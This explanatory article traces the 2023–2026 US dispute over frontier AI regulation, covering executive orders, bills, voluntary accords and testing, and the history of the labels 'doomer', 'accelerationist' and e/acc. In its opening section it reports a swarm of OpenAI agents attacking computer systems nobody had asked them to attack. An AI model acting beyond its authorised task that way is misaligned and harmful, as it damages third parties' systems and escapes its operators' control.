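# The "Let It Rip" and Safety-First Camps in US AI Policy, and the Labels "Accelerationist" and "Doomer"

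## What the two camps disagree about

American politicians, officials and technology executives disagree about how fast companies should develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and who, if anyone, should check them for danger. The hands-off side wants few or no new AI-specific rules. The safety-first side wants models tested, or proven safe, before companies scale them up further or release them. Supporters of fast development call people who warn of catastrophe "doomers", and critics call these supporters "accelerationists", a name some of them also use for themselves.

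### The split in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed "pacing", in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

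Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, agreed the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace AI development.

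President Donald Trump rejected CEOs' calls for an AI slowdown. When reporters raised the matter on 13 September at his golf resort in Ireland, he said that the United States led China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for bringing up things that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he called the warnings "a hoax" during a phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, who also thinks the risks are overblown. Trump added that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

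The news site Axios headlined its account of the week "Let 'er rip vs. hit the brakes". Tech Brew, a business newsletter, had already described an administration that "came in promising to let AI rip" in *Trump's AI reversal*, written after the White House began to consider vetting new models. In August, the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) asked whether Washington meant to "review and license or let her rip". All three writers used the phrase in their own words rather than quoting an official, so "let it rip" is best read as an outside description of the hands-off posture.

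The headline of *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) fits the president and the heads of the AI companies better than it fits the two parties. The article described Democrats as agreeing that the issue was urgent but not on what to do. Some Republicans had meanwhile moved towards restraint. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that development must slow.

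The two sides disagree less about speed than about whether government should help companies slow down. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". David Sacks, a venture investor who was Trump's chief adviser on AI until March 2026, said he would support any company that chose to slow down because its own unreleased models frightened it. But he rejected the request for government help, saying "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the same argument. To Sacks, the request looked like regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the companies they cover, in this case by holding back newer rivals.

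The dispute is therefore largely about whether companies need to be compelled. Sacks has a point if the danger lies in what one company does, because that company can remove it by acting alone. But if the danger lies in competition, a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that do not, and one of them builds the dangerous model anyway. Amodei holds the second view. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever other companies did, but argued that limiting the pace of progress requires agreement among companies. Because competition law may forbid such an agreement, he also asked Washington for a waiver.

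### Frontier models and who knows what about them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and look for weaknesses in a computer network, so a rule aimed at a single use will miss the others. Because the frontier moves with each release, lawmakers often define it by the amount of computation used in training. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, set a reporting threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Companies can estimate that figure before training starts, which helps when a rule has to apply early, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do.

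Developers hold most of the information about these models. Nobody can determine a model's abilities from its design alone, so the developer learns them by testing the model, often well before release. Outsiders can repeat the tests only if the company grants access. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported, for instance, that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use over safety concerns. Even full access to a finished model doesn't show how the company trained it, and a fault may have begun in training. Amodei therefore wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to both training and the final product. He compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

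The gap in knowledge makes the political argument harder to settle. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) observed that the companies know most about their systems and also have a commercial interest in how governments regulate them. A developer's warning is therefore the best-informed evidence available, but it comes from an interested party. Governments are not neutral either, since wanting to lead the world in AI can pull them towards faster development. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, concluded that the country should not accept what these systems produce on "institutional faith" in place of evidence that others can verify.

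### Forms of oversight, from lightest to heaviest

Frontier oversight means any outside check on frontier models. People who say they are for or against "regulation" may have in mind checks with very different requirements.

| Form | What it requires of a company |
|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Keep a promise that no court or agency enforces |
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans, test results and accidents, or report them to the government |
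| Liability after harm | Pay for damage that its model causes, if a court holds it responsible |
| Outside audit | Let independent examiners check whether its safety controls work |
| Pre-release review | Give a model to government or outside testers before the public may use it |
| Licence | Obtain permission before it develops or deploys a model |
| Power to block training | Stop, or never start, a training run when an authority so orders |
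| Ban | Refrain from building a given kind of system at all |

The order is approximate. A strict audit may burden a company more than a brief review, and the burden of liability depends on what courts decide. The content of a check is also separate from its legal force. On 29 September 2026, two weeks after he had called the warnings a hoax, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of the large AI companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the leaders promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. The accord therefore calls for an outside audit but has only the force of a pledge, which Trump called "morally binding". Amodei and Huang, who had taken opposite positions on the slowdown, both signed. The text left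 open the possibility of the steps later becoming law.

Disclosure is the least demanding of the checks that would need a statute, and it has support in both parties. Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have worked on a plan that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Liability, unlike the other checks, needs no new regulator. Sacks opposes new rules, but he reminded the companies that they already face "massive product-liability exposure" if one of their products enables a damaging cyberattack. Relying on liability will satisfy people who think a company could pay for the likely harms, but those who fear a disaster too large for any court to repair prefer checks before release.

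A licensing requirement lets the government block a model's release, whereas after a review the company may remain free to release the model whatever the testers find. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has proposed that developers submit frontier models to the Energy Department and get permission before deploying them, with nationalisation as a possible outcome, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wants the government to regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, according to Gioino's *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (2026). Industry opinion on licensing has shifted. Altman urged senators to regulate AI in 2023, but two years later he told them that requiring prior approval would be "disastrous". R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025)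 describes this change alongside a similar change of tone in Congress.

There are fewer examples of heavy regulation. Congress has passed no AI-specific safety law, so it has given no agency a power designed to stop a training run. The government came closest in June 2026, when the White House used export-control law to block two models Anthropic had already trained, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks. It feared that users could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go furthest. They want to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators.

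### Who can act in the United States

The president can act fastest, through executive orders that tell federal agencies how to use powers they already have, but the next president can cancel those orders. Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it the most comprehensive US policy on AI up to that time. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to write a plan for American dominance in AI. The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed over 90 federal actions, according to *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings. In *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, Goldman (2025) called the launch a "victory lap" for the accelerationists, whom she defined as people who want AI developed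 and deployed as quickly as possible.

Trump's own policy has shifted back and forth. In May 2026, amid alarm over what Mythos could do, the White House considered an order that would have given the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Technology investors and executives talked Trump out of it, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The order he signed in June let companies decide whether to submit their models for review.

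Only Congress can create new legal duties for the whole country, with penalties and an agency to enforce them. Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members have introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. None has led to a comprehensive statute. A bill needs a majority in each house and then the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Basu thought consensus unlikely until early 2029, when Trump's term ends, whichever party controlled Congress. After the November elections, Londono (2026), writing for Cato in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argued that the prospect of a veto created an opening for light rules, because heavy ones would not survive it. Congress can also investigate without passing a law. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has asked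 for a select committee with subpoena power, which could force companies to reveal some of what they now keep private.

States can pass their own laws unless a federal law overrides them, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the attempt failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, 2025). The idea returned in the debate over a framework for frontier models from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules.

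The federal government does most of its own testing at a small centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses the spelling "CAISSI".) The centre tests models that companies agree to hand over, but it does not license anything. It also works with companies on methods, such as a benchmark for risks in chemistry that Scale AI published in October 2026.

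How much such testing can narrow the gap in knowledge depends on who sees the results. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). It did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader, it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described concern about its independence. A company's rivals, Congress and the public therefore learn little from federal tests, even when the company cooperates fully.

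### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman urges a Senate committee to regulate AI |
| October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order and signs Executive Order 14179 |
| May 2025 | Altman tells senators that a requirement of prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| July 2025 | The Senate drops a ten-year bar on state AI regulation; the White House releases its AI Action Plan |
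| May 2026 | The White House weighs vetting models before release, and Trump backs off |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order that keeps review voluntary; his administration blocks two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks |
| August 2026 | The White House finalises voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities |
| 12–14 September 2026 | Amodei calls for a slowdown, rival chief executives agree, and Trump rejects it |
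| 29 September 2026 | Trump and AI company leaders sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits |
| November 2026 | Voters elect a new Congress, some of whose members want strict AI rules that Trump could veto |

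## Where the words "doomer" and "accelerationist" came from

Both labels are older than the dispute over AI. "Doomer" spread through internet forums about oil and climate change before anyone applied it to AI researchers, and a critic used "accelerationism" as a name for a school of philosophy. Each word kept some of its earlier meaning when people began using it about AI.

### "Doomer" before AI

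Merriam-Webster lists two old senses of *doomer*: a judge who pronounces sentence, and a person who foretells disaster. The playwright Robert Greene used the second in the late 16th century. The modern sense took hold on message boards about peak oil, the theory that world oil production would soon reach its maximum and then decline for good. Barry Popik, who researches the history of American words, traced it to 23 February 2005, when a member of one board invited the others to sort its best-known posters into optimists, moderates and doomers. The doomers were those who thought it was "all over for the human race".

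Some members liked the name, and one posted that August about "being a happy doomer". Others thought it was unfair. In March 2005 a member told a man who had called himself a doomer that he was really "a fighter", because nobody who believed all effort was futile would go to so much trouble.

In September 2018, users of the anonymous message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon, a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had "simply stopped trying". He was one of a set of mocking figures whose names rhymed with "boomer". A year later the word reached a wider public through arguments over an essay by the novelist Jonathan Franzen, who thought it was too late to avert a climate catastrophe. People who wanted action on the climate used "doomer" against people who had given up on it. The climate scientist Michael Mann argued that doomism leads to the same inaction as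 denial. In the AI debate, by contrast, it is mostly opponents of new rules who use the word, against people who ask for them.

### "Doomer" in the AI debate

It is unclear who first used "doomer" about AI. In July 2022 the founders of e/acc, the online movement for faster technology, were still calling their opponents "AGI alarmists". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) By the spring of 2023 "doomer" was in use. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and an open letter had called for a pause in developing anything stronger. On 9 April the Proof In Progress newsletter *Doomerism Marketing is dangerous too!* (2023) described the critics of ChatGPT as "AI doomers".

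The newsletter's examples show how loosely people used the word from the start. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks advanced AI will very probably kill everyone, and Timnit Gebru, who studies the harm AI does now and is scathing about predictions of extinction. Other writers used the label as an accusation. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* mocked the doomers for having "no evidence and no nuance". In November 2023, a week after President Biden's order on AI, TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* conceded that the doomers might have reached their conclusions in good faith, but warned that others were exploiting them.

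People use "AI doomer" for someone who holds any of at least three beliefs. The mildest is that AI might cause human extinction and that the chance is large enough to justify costly precautions. Many AI researchers and several heads of AI companies believe this. A stronger belief, which Yudkowsky holds, is that extinction is likely but still worth trying to prevent. The strongest is that nothing can prevent it. Hardly anyone in the AI debate believes that, though it is the closest of the three to the dictionary definition of a doomer as someone who often thinks that "nothing can be done".

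An essay from Human Progress makes the strongest version of the charge of fatalism. It compares Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrongly predicted mass famine in the 1970s, and says both men are fatalists for whom there is nothing to do but wait for death. The comparison is fair as a warning about confident predictions, but the charge of fatalism is wrong because Yudkowsky campaigns to stop the development he fears. The same objection had appeared on the peak-oil forum in 2005: people who lobby for a law do not believe that effort is futile.

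### p(doom)

In probability theory, P(X) is the probability that X happens. A programmer, Tim Tyler, was apparently the first to write "P(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Researchers adopted it as shorthand and partly as a dark joke. The term became widely known in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, began to warn about the dangers of AI.

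The number is hard to interpret because people answer different questions. Someone might see a 50% chance that superintelligent AI arrives this century, and a 20% chance of disaster if it does. Leaving aside disasters from weaker AI, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. That person could honestly report either 20% or 10%. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives 50%, but only if someone builds superintelligence. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives more than 10% for extinction within a decade.

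The meaning of "doom" also varies. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but about a 20% chance of extinction. Hinton has given two answers to the same question, above 50% based on his own reasoning and 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. Lists that rank people by p(doom) therefore compare figures that measure different things, and surveys of AI researchers have the same problem.

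On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking everyone taking part for their p(doom). The forum was the eighth in a series he held to teach senators about AI, and it was about long-term risks and "preventing doomsday scenarios" (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). One participant told Axios that the question was "kind of surreal" (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). The answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed to reporters that the subject had come up but would not give them his own number.

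His caution is understandable. Researchers had used p(doom) to find out quickly where they disagreed, but a politician who gives a high figure sounds like a doomer, and one who gives zero will look careless if anything goes wrong. Some critics want to drop the term because they think people use it mainly to show that they belong to a group that takes the risk seriously, rather than to convey much about the risk itself.

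### From accelerationism to e/acc

Benjamin Noys, a British critical theorist, gave accelerationism its name, which he borrowed from the science-fiction writer Roger Zelazny. He used it to criticize thinkers who held that the way to transform capitalist society was to intensify capitalism's own forces. The idea goes back to the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari in the 1970s. Its best-known advocate is Nick Land, an English philosopher who worked at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land saw capitalism as an independent force that was remaking society, and he expected artificial intelligence to eventually do away with the human species as we know it.

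"Accelerationist" began as an opponent's word, but some people soon adopted it, much as members of the peak-oil forums had called themselves doomers. Those who adopted it included left-wing writers who hoped to get beyond capitalism and, from the 2010s, white supremacists who wanted to cause social collapse through violence. The AI movement has no connection with that violence, but reports on terrorism still use "accelerationist" in the white supremacists' sense.

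A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes a mixed reception, including several people who asked what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was "now just a buzzword". The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a great deal of money and effort into AI safety. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The investor Joe Lonsdale, a supporter, has described e/acc as a "cultural counterforce to the degrowth and doomer movements".

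### The argument from thermodynamics

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), another pseudonymous founder, set out the movement's reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The argument has six steps:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns it into entropy, roughly speaking into waste heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. The two founders conclude that futures in which matter does this better are exponentially more probable.
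2. Living things do it well, and many copies do it better than one. The universe therefore favours whatever replicates, and evolution is a special case of the principle.
3. Intelligence helps living things to find resources, and it adapts faster than evolution does, so the same tendency favours intelligence.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms made up of many minds. Markets send resources to the useful ones, which makes capitalism itself a form of intelligence. The founders credit this idea to Land.
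5. A population adapts faster when its members differ more in fitness, according to a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. Regulation reduces that variety, and regulators cannot understand so complex a system well enough to steer it.
6. People should therefore let the process run and help to speed it up. In doing so they follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, which need not be biological.

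The founders derive step 1 from the Crooks fluctuation theorem, but it does not follow from the theorem alone. The theorem compares a process with its exact reverse. A process that produces an amount of entropy S is more likely than its reverse by a factor of e^(S/k), where k is Boltzmann's constant, so processes that produce a lot of entropy almost never run backwards. This does not mean that matter will do whatever produces the most entropy, because what it does also depends on which arrangements it can reach and how quickly. Thermodynamics gives the direction of a process but not its speed, which is a problem for a theory of acceleration. The weakness matters because, as *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* puts it, this principle is "at the core" of the movement.

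Step 5 also has a gap. Variety helps a population because the failures die out and the rest carry on, as when some companies go bankrupt. It would not help if one failure destroyed everyone, which is the case the safety-first side worries about.

The argument's main weakness is in step 6, where "tends to" becomes "should". Even if the universe does favour intelligence that spreads and consumes energy, that does not make the outcome good or give anyone a duty to hasten it. A reader commenting below the notes illustrated this with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her death is the will of the universe and her body will return useful nutrients to the soil. Nobody would accept this as a reason not to treat her, even if the doctor is right about the nutrients.

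According to a contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion among effective altruists, supporters of e/acc tend to answer the objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. This answer undermines the movement's purpose. If nobody can resist the process, it doesn't need e/acc's help and regulators can't harm it. But if regulators can slow it down, as step 5 assumes, people have a choice, and they need a reason other than physics to choose speed.

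Critics have also accused Verdon of not caring whether the minds that replace humans will be conscious. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says this is false, and the notes do say that consciousness should spread to the stars. But they offer almost no support for their assumption that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious ones.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Few of the people now called accelerationists rely on this physics. The movement became better known in 2023, when the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. That October, Andreessen, co-founder of the web browser company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". It argues that technology is the main source of wealth and happiness and that society should advance it as fast as possible. He wrote that he believed in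 accelerationism, cited Land, and named Beff Jezos among the movement's "patron saints".

His main argument about AI, however, is that it could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. He wrote that slowing it down will therefore lead to more deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". This argument can persuade people who have no interest in entropy, but it also makes a serious accusation against anyone who asks for delay. Andreessen said his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but his list of those ideas included "existential risk" and "tech ethics", which are fields that people work in.

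Vox's *The AI industry’s civil war* (2026) distinguishes the founders' "provocative and idiosyncratic" views from mainstream accelerationism, which it sums up as great optimism about AI and a libertarian attitude to regulation. The word has also come to describe an interest group. Hausenloy (2025), an AI policy researcher, used "accelerationists" for one of three factions competing to shape President Trump's AI policy, and counted Andreessen's firm, Meta and Nvidia among them. The other two factions were national security hawks and the populist right.

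### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, a month after the manifesto, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Many commentators described the episode as a battle in which doomers on the board had tried to stop an accelerationist and lost. Two months later, the Berkman Klein Center's *Two warring visions of AI* (2024) introduced an article by Ethan Zuckerman, who argued that the struggle between the two groups would define how AI evolves.

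The story was plausible. Of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had links to effective altruism, and Ilya Sutskever was leading OpenAI's research on how to control very powerful AI.

Later evidence fits the story badly. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days in Altman's place, takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, with a p(doom) of 5–50%, but he wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a law firm's review, which found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that finding and did not publish the full review, but the directors who removed Altman have given a similar account. Toner said in 2024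 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

Safety did play a part in Altman's removal. Toner also said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, and directors cannot oversee safety without trusting what the chief executive tells them. But a director with no fear of extinction could make the same complaint. The people involved also did not divide neatly into two camps. Sutskever voted to remove Altman, then signed the staff letter demanding his return. Six months earlier, Altman himself had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

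Before the crisis, too, the debate had looked like more than a contest between two sides. In September 2023, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* treated those who warned of extinction as only one of three groups. But two tribes made a simpler story, which had reached Washington by December. That month, Schumer asked for p(doom) figures, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned a defence conference against "effective acceleration", saying "you can't break things when you are talking about AI".

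### What the names imply

Supporters of e/acc also use "decel", short for "decelerationist", for both advocates of lower economic growth and people who want to slow AI. Studio Dirt also found "safetycels" used around September 2023 for people who put safety first. That word cannot be short for any verb, so its ending probably comes from "incel", slang for a man who resents his lack of a sex life.

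| Name | Who uses it | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Doomer | Mostly opponents, and a few people of themselves | Gloom or panic, or that the person has given up |
| Accelerationist | Some supporters, critics and reporters | A deliberate choice of speed; from critics, also indifference to harm |
| e/acc | Mostly supporters | Membership of a movement |
| Decel | Opponents | Hostility to progress in general |
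| Safetycel | Opponents | The same, with a sexual insult |
| Safetyist | Outsiders looking for a short name | That safety is an ideology |

"Accelerationist" describes what someone wants, whereas "doomer" describes a forecast and, by suggestion, a state of mind, so the two main labels are not true opposites. A person can reject the first by pointing to the policies they support. "Doomer" is harder to answer because it hints at depression, and a calm reply doesn't show that the forecast is right. Vox's definitions have the same imbalance. Its accelerationists want AI to advance as quickly as possible, while its doomers think extinction is "all but certain" unless someone radically constrains AI. Amodei fits neither description. Other attacks are about honesty or money. Trump's "hoax" suggests deceit, and the later phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" suggests that somebody profits from the gloom.

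A label for people's beliefs is also a poor guide to the effects of their actions. Salon (2024) argued that the doomers had done more than the accelerationists to speed up AGI. Its first example was Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who calls AI "by far the biggest risk" of the century and invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

Some people have accepted the label. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast called Doom Debates, called himself an "AI doomer" in the title of a 2025 episode. Members of LessWrong, a forum used by many of the people the word describes, have disagreed about it. One argued that it turns a belief, which evidence might change, into an identity that people defend, and suggested "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned" instead. Another replied that critics would keep saying "doomer" until the people it describes agreed on something better. Yudkowsky had already given up "AI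 safety", which he thought had come to mean short-term topics that were easy to publish and fund, and tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", which few others adopted. LessWrong still hosts Landau-Taylor's essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, proposed replacing "doomer" with a scale. People who put the risk below 2% would be "fractionalists", those at 2–20% "wary", those at 20–80% "alarmed" and those above 80% "grim". He suggested separate terms for views on whether and when anyone should build AGI, which "doomer" does not distinguish from estimates of the risk. None of these names has caught on.

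## The case for letting development run

People whom critics call accelerationists want speed for different reasons. Followers of e/acc value it for its own sake, as part of a process they think the universe favours. Trump administration officials value it for the benefits they expect it to bring the country, mainly economic growth, better medicine and military strength. Officials and their allies in industry make four independent arguments against new rules: delay means lost lives and income, nobody yet knows enough to write good rules, existing law already constrains developers, and open competition prevents a few firms or the state from controlling AI.

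### Speed as a means

Trump's Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In it, he told officials to identify actions taken under Biden's order that might obstruct this policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. A December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), opens with a similar appeal to "national and economic security and dominance".

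Vice President JD Vance made this case at an international summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Factba.se's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He compared AI to the steam engine and argued that a new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks. R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a statement of permissionless innovation, the principle that people may try new things without asking the government first.

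Vance also promised that AI would make workers more productive and would "never replace human beings". The founders of e/acc could not make the second promise, because they want intelligence to spread whether or not it is human. People who support speed for the sake of national security have a reason to hold back a model when there is evidence that it endangers national security, and in May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model led the White House to consider doing so. The same evidence would not give someone who thinks speed is good in itself a reason to reconsider.

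### What delay would cost

In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen predicted that every child would have an AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator, and that productivity would grow much faster. He called developing AI a moral obligation and wanted the big companies to be free to build it "as fast and aggressively as they can". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) predicted "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and one of the plan's three signatories, argued in an April 2025 speech that America's technological stagnation in recent decades had been a choice.

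If a new drug would save 50,000 lives a year, 50,000 people die for each year it is delayed. Nobody can name these victims, because nobody knows which patients the drug would have saved, but the victims of a dangerous drug can be identified and can sue. A regulator who fears blame will therefore tend to be too cautious. The same argument applies to AI, so any proposal to slow it down should count the people who would die because of the delay.

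How many people that is depends on what a rule delays. The Action Plan says the main bottleneck is not necessarily the supply of models but "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations. A hospital that hasn't started using last year's model loses little if next year's arrives three months late. The plan attributes slow adoption partly to distrust and to "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", so some rules might bring the benefits sooner. Faster adoption wouldn't help with discoveries that need a stronger model than any that exists today, and a rule that delays such a model would delay those discoveries too.

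The harm from delay also depends on the type of rule. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the review the White House considered in May 2026 would have taken 90 days, which Sacks and industry leaders called an eternity in frontier AI. If a company can train its next model during the review, each model reaches the public 90 days late, but the delays do not add up. If it has to wait 90 days before starting the next model, it falls almost a year behind over four generations. The argument from lost lives is therefore much stronger against pacing development than against review before release. Whether any delay is justified also depends on how likely it is to prevent a catastrophe.

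In August 2026 Sacks accused Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation is one example. Supporters of speed can point to nuclear power, where American companies almost stopped ordering reactors after the 1970s, although high costs and the accident at Three Mile Island also put buyers off. People writing rules for frontier models also have much less evidence than aviation regulators, who could learn from crashes that investigators had studied in detail.

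### Rules that could go out of date

Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who runs the federal personnel office, co-chairs the task force on "super intelligence" that Trump set up in the autumn of 2026. He told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the worst mistake would be "to assume a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that had unintended consequences. The Action Plan makes the argument more briefly, calling AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

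The EU's AI Act gives this argument some support. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with rules that depended mainly on what a system was for. ChatGPT, which people could use for almost anything, came out in November 2022, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before finishing the law. Biden's reporting threshold had a similar weakness, because it would miss capable models once companies could get the same abilities from less computation.

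But waiting also has risks. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that governments can easily change the course of a new technology but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, too many people depend on it for change to be easy. Open-weight models are an extreme case, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Ignorance is also a better argument against some rules than against others. A law that prescribes a specific technical test may be obsolete within a year, but a duty to report accidents and test results would give the government the knowledge that Kupor thinks it lacks. In the Action Plan, officials admitted that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and asked for more research, but they could have concluded that developers should disclose more. Congress can also give a law an expiry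 date, or set the aim and let an agency update the details. Relying on an agency has become harder since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so Congress would have to spell out the agency's powers.

Kupor does not oppose all rules. He suggested that his task force, which has 120 days, might divide AI regulation among several agencies. But he named no finding that would show it was time to regulate, and since AI keeps advancing, people could say indefinitely that it is too early. Meanwhile, the government has had to improvise. When it wanted to block two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used export-control law, which Congress wrote to restrict what foreigners can obtain, not to decide whether a product is safe.

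### Liability instead of approval

Sacks replied to Amodei in September 2026 that AI companies are already accountable under the law. According to Constantin's *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he objected to an approval process that would replace product liability. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic".

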